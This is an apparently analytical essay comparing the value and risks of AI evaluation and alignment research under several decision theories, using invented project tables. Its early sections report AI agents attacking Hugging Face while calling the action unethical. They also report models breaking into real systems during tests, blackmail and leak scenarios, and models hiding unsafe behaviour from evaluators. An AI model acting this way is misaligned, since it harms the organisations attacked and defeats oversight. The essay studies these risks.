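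OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside experts work inside them, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this is voluntary. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first such evaluator and will pay for its work. The two already run a joint business group, so Accenture has other business at stake and a reason to be reassuring.

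The accidents may have done good as well as harm. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". Finding out in July 2026 was valuable if agents would otherwise have behaved like this later, with greater abilities and in more important systems. However, Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did in the tests. To that extent, testing created a danger that ordinary use would not have. The known damage is small compared with the catastrophes evaluation is meant to prevent, but it is the only harm from evaluation discussed here that anyone has directly observed.

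### Does alignment research make models behave better?

Alignment research should reduce the chance that a model deceives people, seeks power or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. This research is needed partly because more capable models don't always behave better. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse, with a rank correlation of -0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour.

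Safety training seems to help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that it reduced agents' vulnerability much more than an increase in general capability would be expected to. This is the most direct evidence of benefit in these sources, but it concerns failures that researchers already know how to test for. Nobody can yet check whether the same methods would control a system much more capable than the people overseeing it.

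The 2026 accidents are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's tests, only the newest model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real. Anthropic regards this as consistent with progress but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also thinks its accidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. That explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the system was real and continued. It doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents described their actions in their reasoning as out of scope and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

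### The dispute over learning from human feedback

The oldest worry about alignment research is that it makes AI more useful, which brings in money and users and so speeds up development. The dispute has centred on learning from human feedback, a method meant to make a model do what people want. People compare or rate the model's answers, and developers train it to give answers that people would rate highly.

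Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argued that training a model to please human raters can also improve its general abilities, because people prefer the summaries, answers and computer code that a smarter model writes. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects capabilities externalities. They found the same problem in work on truthfulness, because one way to make a model say fewer false things is to teach it more facts. Researchers who want a clearer gain in safety could instead work on honesty, or on making a model's confidence match its accuracy.

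Ren and colleagues collected arguments on both sides. Defenders of alignment research say that how capable a system is differs from how easily it can be directed towards a goal. They argue that a system might keep its skills in a new situation while its goals go wrong, which would make a more skilful system more dangerous. Critics reply that companies measure alignment by what customers want from an assistant, so the word has come to cover ordinary product development. Ren and colleagues regard all these arguments as unreliable and offer their correlations as a better guide.

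The correlations support the critics' complaint about measurement. Some models without any chat training scored higher on MT-Bench than many models with it. But the correlations don't show that learning from feedback speeds up AI by making models more capable. If bigger models score better on the two benchmarks because they are smarter, the scores could track capability perfectly even if feedback training had no effect on it. To test for that effect, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without the training. To find out whether the training hastened AI development, they would also need to know what the model's developers would otherwise have done.

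Later evidence from Anthropic indicates that useful assistants can speed up AI research, which is one step of the argument. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration there to AI, which staff use largely as a research assistant. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These self-reports are weak evidence about the size of the effect, and the 1.9-fold estimate for progress is much smaller. Alignment research probably contributes to the speedup, because an assistant that ignored instructions would not be much use. METR's estimate doesn't separate this contribution from everything else that makes the models useful, so how much alignment research speeds up development is still open to debate.

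### Easier misuse

A model that reliably does what its user wants will also do it for a user with bad aims. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do harm. It notes that although GPT-5 is a much better model than GPT-2, one could judge it less safe, because GPT-2 could not have helped design a weapon.

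Models do carry out harmful requests. In Wang and colleagues' results for AgentHarm, Mistral-Large met about 76% of the grading criteria for harmful tasks on average, compared with 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. The score doesn't distinguish between refusing a task and trying but failing, so Llama's low score may reflect failed attempts and not just refusals it was trained to make.

These figures show that misuse is possible, but not whether alignment research has made it easier. Alignment research also includes training models to refuse harmful requests, so its net effect depends on whether it does more to make models helpful or to make them refuse, and on whether the refusals hold up against attempts to get around them. None of these studies compares these two effects.

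### Judging work by safety relative to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure how much a safety method improves general capability as well as safety, and favour work that improves the balance between the two. They suggest that more cautious researchers look for methods that leave capability almost unchanged. Such methods exist, at least in image recognition. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs, but researchers have also improved detection without raising accuracy much.

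A better balance between safety and capability can still lead to more harm. Suppose a system has a serious failure once in 10 years on average, and each failure does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units a year. A new method doubles the time between failures to 20 years and makes the system 50% more capable, so safety improves by more than capability. If the harm per failure grows in proportion to capability, it rises to 150 units, and the expected harm falls to 7.5 units a year. But if it grows with the cube of capability, it rises to about 338 units, and the expected harm rises to 16.9 units a year. The stricter version of the proposal avoids this problem because it leaves capability unchanged.

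The proposal also needs a baseline for what would have happened without the safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the idea that safety researchers should advance capabilities themselves, partly because so many other people already do. But that also makes the capability side effects of safety research less serious. If someone else would have discovered the same improvement a month later, the safety researcher has brought it forward by only a month.

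### Does safety raise the height of the fall?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could do harm even if they work as intended and have no side effects on capability. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher. It is kinder to refuse, because a fall now would break a few bones, while a later fall from higher up might kill her.

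They think that AI may be in the same position, and their argument has four premises:

1. A serious failure of AI safety will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is wrong. They exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

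The argument depends on the first premise more than it might seem to. Suppose AI grows steadily more powerful, so that a failure in the first year does 1 unit of harm, one in the second year does 2, and so on, and that development ends with the first failure. The table shows the expected harm for three levels of safety. In the first two columns of results, the danger ends after a fixed time because people find a lasting solution or stop building more powerful systems.

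| Chance of failure each year | Danger lasts 10 years | Danger lasts 20 years | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 100 |

If the danger never ends, Cappelen and colleagues are right that every improvement in safety makes the expected result worse. If it lasts 10 years, every improvement helps, because it raises the chance of getting through the whole period without a failure. If it lasts 20 years, a modest improvement can do harm even though a large one would help. Cutting the yearly risk from 20% to 10% makes the expected result worse, but cutting it to 1% makes it much better.

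Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve very strong safety. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect control gets harder and harder to achieve while destruction requires no precision, and that danger will sometimes get ahead even if protection grows at the same rate. These are good reasons to doubt that a safeguard could work forever, but they are less persuasive against one that has to work for only ten years. The first premise could also be false if, as Rethink Priorities assumes, the risk falls after a "time of perils", though nobody has measured how long such a period would last.

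The second premise may also stop applying once AI is powerful enough that a failure would kill everyone. After that, a delay gives people more time without making the eventual failure much worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a maximum level of damage would limit their argument, but suggest that the damage from AI may have no maximum, because there are fates worse than extinction.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring how the whole world fares from how bad the first failure is. In the table, development ends when AI first fails. If development continues with the same yearly chance of failure, the expected total damage over 10 years is 11 units at 20% and 5.5 at 10%, so the safety measure halves it. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes his first attack worse, but is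 obviously right. They reply that the future of AI is less certain than the terrorist's plan, and that an early disaster might make later ones less likely.

The accidents of 2026 are a small test of whether early failures stop AI development. They led to pauses, more monitoring and more access for evaluators, but METR still found no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic, and thought development could get faster. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and governments might respond very differently to that. But someone who withholds safety measures in the hope that a small disaster will prevent a larger one is relying on a reaction that the accidents so far have not produced.

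Safety measures also differ in whether they help AI developers climb. Cappelen and colleagues note that handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab as she falls, so they might be worth providing. Alignment research is like chalk if it only postpones failure, and more like handles if it also limits what a failing system does. If a developer stops because of an evaluation, the system stays at a lower height than it would otherwise have reached, so the third premise is false of that evaluation. If a developer continues because of a mistaken evaluation, the system reaches a greater height and the fall is no less likely.

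## How does the ranking of evaluation and alignment research change with the theory?

Nobody seems to have published a study that scores evaluation and alignment research separately under several decision theories. Rethink Priorities' grant model uses the right method, but it scores whole funds. The researchers combine estimates for the projects they expect a fund to support, so an AI safety fund's score doesn't show how much of its benefit or harm comes from each kind of research.

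In a 2024 talk closer to this subject, Clatterbuck asked which projects look good under every kind of risk aversion, because they are unlikely to make things worse, likely to make a difference, and fairly predictable. In biosecurity, she put protective equipment and air filtration in the safest group, and hunting for or engineering dangerous viruses in the riskiest. In AI, she called "governance and evaluations" fairly safe, a pause in development a little riskier, and work on new abilities for AI agents riskier still. She warned that this ranking was speculative, and it doesn't include alignment research. Two years after the talk, AI models broke into real organisations during tests, so it is now harder to assume that evaluation rarely backfires.

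Clatterbuck puts governance among the safest kinds of AI work, but Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) reported that doubts about whether work does good or harm came up more often in governance than in technical alignment research, where they also occur. "Governance" covers everything from safety standards to international treaties, so both could be right about different projects. Neither compares evaluation with alignment research.

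### The break-even chance of harm

A funder can make the comparison herself, and she may not need a precise estimate of how likely a project is to backfire. She can work out the chance of backfiring above which the project would be worse than doing nothing, then ask whether the true chance is plausibly higher or lower.

Suppose a project gains G with probability g, loses L with probability h, and otherwise has no effect. Its score is positive when:

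- EV: gG > hL
- REU with r(p) = p²: g²G > L × h(2 - h)
- WLU with the stepped weights: 0.5gG > 2hL

The h(2 - h) in the second line is the weight REU gives to the loss. The chance of avoiding harm is 1 - h, which REU squares, and 1 - (1 - h)² = h(2 - h). With the payoffs and chances of success of Bold and Moderate, the break-even chances of harm are:

| Project | EV | WLU | REU |
|---|---|---|---|
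| Bold | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Moderate | positive at any chance | 37.5% | about 26% |

If Bold's chance of harm is somewhere between 1% and 20%, people who agree about every fact can disagree about its sign. For Moderate, they can disagree only if it backfires more than a quarter of the time. (The 37.5% depends on the stepped weights. With the smooth curve 100/(100 + x), Moderate's WLU is positive at any chance of harm, while Bold's break-even stays at 5%.)

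The three theories differ in how much larger a project's expected benefit, gG, must be than its expected harm, hL. Under EV, it only has to be larger. Under stepped WLU, it must be four times as large, whatever the project. Under REU, the multiple is (2 - h)/g, which, if harm is unlikely, is about 20 for a project with a 10% chance of success and about 7 for one with a 30% chance. Of the two cautious theories, REU is therefore much stricter about projects that are unlikely to succeed, but more lenient once the chance of success is above about one half.

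Open Philanthropy gives an example that wasn't meant to test decision theories. A $1 million grant has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. Its EV is 20, half of what it would be if the harmful outcomes had no effect. The same grant scores -20 under both REU and stepped WLU. If the other numbers stay fixed, the grant breaks even at a 40% chance of harm under EV, 10% under WLU and about 8% under REU.

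### Two evaluations and two kinds of alignment research

At first glance, evaluation seems to match Moderate, since tests often tell developers something useful, and alignment research seems to match Bold, since most research leads nowhere but a success could matter enormously. Effective Altruism Funds' example of high-risk funding is grants to independent researchers, including some working on AI safety, because any one piece of research will probably not be useful.

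But each category contains very different projects. The table compares four invented examples, each with a 5% chance of harm. As before, the last column assumes that the value of the rest of the world is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 and doesn't depend on the project.

| Project | Gain | Loss | EV | WLU | REU of the difference | Gain in REU of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
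| Release test | +10, probability 0.3 | -2 | 2.9 | 1.44 | 0.71 | 2.88 |
| Published benchmark | +20, probability 0.3 | -20 | 5 | 1.11 | -0.15 | 4.89 |
| Basic alignment method | +100, probability 0.1 | -10 | 9.5 | 4 | 0.03 | 8.62 |
| Product improvement | +10, probability 0.5 | -50 | 2.5 | -3.13 | -2.38 | 2.33 |

The release test is for one developer, which has agreed to delay a model that fails. If the test misses something, the harm is small because the developer keeps its other safeguards. The published benchmark reaches many developers, so it can do more good, but it can also falsely reassure all of them or show them how to train a more dangerous model. The basic method rarely works, but when it does, it makes many later systems safer. The product improvement, which makes an assistant follow instructions better, is the most likely of the four to help, but also the most damaging if it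 mainly speeds up the development of dangerous AI.

Under EV, one alignment project ranks first and the other ranks last. The same is true under WLU, although the product improvement is worse than doing nothing. Under REU of the difference, the release test ranks first, the basic method is barely better than doing nothing, and the other two projects are harmful. So none of these theories ranks evaluation as a whole above alignment research as a whole, or the reverse. Switching WLU to the smooth weights doesn't change the sign of any project, but it ranks the benchmark above the release test.

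The basic method's REU score turns negative at a 5.1% chance of harm, while the release test's stays positive up to about 26%. A funder who follows REU therefore needs to know much more about the method's side effects than about the test's. With these payoffs, the method's EV is positive at any chance of harm, so a funder who follows EV hardly needs to know how often it backfires.

Someone unsure which theory is right could average the scores. With the credences used earlier, 50% in EV, 30% in REU and 20% in WLU, the basic method has an expected choiceworthiness of 5.6, the benchmark 2.7, the release test 2.0 and the product improvement about -0.1. The basic method ranks first by a wide margin because its scores are small, rather than large and negative, under the theories that don't clearly favor it.

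### What could change a project's profile

The release test deserves its place in the ranking only if it can detect the failures that matter. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that most AI evaluation reports average performance, but alignment requires limits on the probability and size of the worst outcomes, which may be rare and hard to sample. Advanced models may also hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so a pass can be a sign of deception.

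Suppose that for these reasons the release test's chance of giving a useful warning falls from 30% to 10%. Its break-even chance of harm then falls to 50% under EV, 12.5% under WLU and 2.5% under REU. Making the test a third as likely to help cuts the REU figure by a factor of ten, because REU squares the chance of success. An evaluator who reports only averages may therefore turn a safe project into one that counts as good or harmful depending on the funder's attitude to risk.

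Reducing the possible loss has the opposite effect. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points to nuclear regulators, who require several independent layers of protection and continuous checks of the assumptions behind a safety case. If developers treated the published benchmark as one layer among several, a misleading pass might do half as much damage. The benchmark's break-even chance of harm under REU would then rise from 4.6% to 9.4%, so its score at a 5% chance would be positive.

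Alignment researchers can likewise choose methods that do little to make a system more capable, or test a method privately before publishing it. A funder can make such precautions a condition of the grant. In borderline cases, this may do more to settle whether the research does good or harm than further argument about which risk function to use.

### If risk concerns the world

Counting risk in the world restores the ranking by EV and makes every project positive, as it did for Bold. In the simpler case where the future is either good or lost, EV and REU rank projects identically for any increasing risk function, because both rank them by how much they raise the probability of a good future. Caution about the world would then give a funder no additional reason to prefer evaluation to alignment research.

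She might have one if some futures are worse than extinction, such as Clatterbuck's example of a long future under an AI dictatorship that makes people miserable. An alignment method that makes AI obey its developers might help prevent extinction without changing what those developers want. A test that reveals whether a system would help a small group seize power might help prevent a dictatorship but not extinction.

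This example uses the earlier probabilities of 0.7 for a good future, 0.2 for extinction and 0.1 for a bad future, and assumes the bad future is as bad as the good one is good. The alignment method lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 and splits that probability between the good and bad futures in a ratio of 7 to 1. The test moves a probability of 0.0035 from the bad future to the good one.

| Project | Gain in EV | Gain in REU of the world |
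|---|---|---|
| Alignment method | 0.0075 | 0.0101 |
| Test for help with seizing power | 0.0070 | 0.0112 |

Both projects do good under both theories, but the theories rank them differently. The cautious theory ranks the test higher because the test makes the worst future less likely, while the method makes it slightly more likely. With a different method and test, the cautious theory could just as easily rank alignment research higher.

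The four-project table also assumes that good and bad effects are independent of how the world is going. If a safety project helps mainly when AI turns out to be dangerous, it works like the earthquake kits, and a funder who is cautious about the world should value it at more than its EV. But speeding up development may also do most of its harm in that case, and then the funder should give that harm more weight too.

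### If the chances are imprecise

Nobody knows the chances of success or harm in the four-project table to the nearest percentage point. Suppose each could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the stated figure, in any combination.

| Project | Range of EV | Range of REU of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Release test | 1.35 to 4.45 | -0.06 to 1.93 |
| Published benchmark | 1.5 to 8.5 | -2.44 to 3.06 |
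| Basic alignment method | 4.25 to 14.75 | -1.19 to 1.76 |
| Product improvement | -1.25 to 6.25 | -6.59 to 3.16 |

EV leaves only the sign of the product improvement unsettled, while REU leaves all four signs unsettled. Stepped WLU settles the signs of the release test and the basic method but not those of the other two. Most of the difference between EV and REU arises because REU squares the chance of success, which turns a threefold range into a ninefold one. Someone who turns to a cautious theory because she doesn't trust her probabilities might therefore find that its verdicts depend on them more heavily.

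Even under EV, the ranking is not quite secure. The basic method's lowest EV is just below the release test's highest, so maximality permits either. The real ranges are probably much wider than these, even before allowing for DiGiovanni's worry about unawareness.

Some projects have more predictable effects than others, though. Clatterbuck contrasts giving a hospital protective equipment, which has fairly foreseeable effects, with changing a country's democracy, which has effects that are very hard to foresee. She expects more surprises when a project changes the system around it, or when people respond to it and to each other. By that standard, an ambiguity-averse funder should prefer the release test, which changes one decision at one company, to the benchmark, which changes what many companies try to achieve. The basic method is harder to rank, because its effect depends on who adopts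 it and how much faster they are then willing to develop AI.

### How funders have responded

Open Philanthropy had this problem in AI governance. In 2020 it wasn't sure whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. It also wasn't sure whether faster AI development would help, by creating growth that makes politics less hostile, or do harm, by leaving less time to prepare. Such doubts often lowered a project's expected value so much that Open Philanthropy didn't prioritise it.

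This came from what Open Philanthropy describes as normal cost-benefit analysis, not from risk aversion. Open Philanthropy compares each project with a minimum return per dollar. Suppose that minimum were 30 units per $1 million. The example grant would pass if it had a 40% chance of helping and no chance of harm, because its EV would be 40. Adding a 20% chance of equally large harm would lower its EV to 20, so it would fail despite doing good in expectation. If the chance of harm were 36%, the EV would be only 4. A risk-neutral funder can therefore turn away from direct projects without thinking that they are worse than nothing.

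Open Philanthropy mostly paid for research into which goals would help, for scholarships and career advice, and for better training and advice for governments and companies. It directly supported a few goals that it had come to think would improve the outcome, such as work on how to become highly confident that an advanced AI system is safe, which is close to what evaluators are trying to achieve.

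Some months later, Luke Muehlhauser, who led this grantmaking, gave more detail in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. After hundreds of hours of discussion with others who had worked on the subject for years, he found very little agreement about which goals do more good than harm, or even about whether slower AI progress would be safer. But he listed particular lines of alignment research among the few goals he considered clearly worth pursuing. Alignment research was probably easier to keep apart from the commercial race to build better assistants when he wrote this, before ChatGPT launched in 2022.

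Muehlhauser advised people to build up skills and credibility for a later "crunch time", when the most important decisions about AI might be made. He was less hopeful about research into which goals to pursue, because several people, himself included, had tried it for years without making the answer much clearer. More research may therefore not settle whether an intervention does good or harm. Training people also carries a risk, since they may go on to do work that speeds up AI development.

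Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, later moved closer to direct work. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen say it focused on research, institutions and talent early on because of the uncertainty at the time. They describe three kinds of grant: "visibility", which includes tests for dangerous abilities and for sabotage; "safeguards", which include training models to be honest and helpful; and "capacity", which still means talent and institutions. They cite new evidence of AI systems misbehaving, wider agreement about the worst risks, and more opportunities to fund. They don't claim to have settled whether each kind of work does good or harm, and they say they will keep adapting as they learn.

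Berger and Oehlsen also don't rank evaluation against alignment research. They point out that evaluations can identify a danger but safeguards are needed to reduce it. This makes separate scores for the two kinds of work somewhat misleading. A release test is worth more if a developer can fix a model that fails, and an alignment method is worth more if someone can check that it worked. A funder who gives everything to whichever scores higher on its own could end up with tests that nobody can act on or methods that nobody can verify.

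Effective Altruism Funds' grantmakers aim to avoid significantly harmful grants, which in effect acts as a filter. In the four-project table, this filter would probably reject the product improvement, because it could lose 50, and accept the release test. The published benchmark is a harder case. If a loss of 20 counts as significant, the filter rejects it despite its higher EV than the release test; otherwise, the filter accepts it even though it is harmful under REU. The grantmakers still have to decide how large a harm, and how high a chance of it, they will accept.
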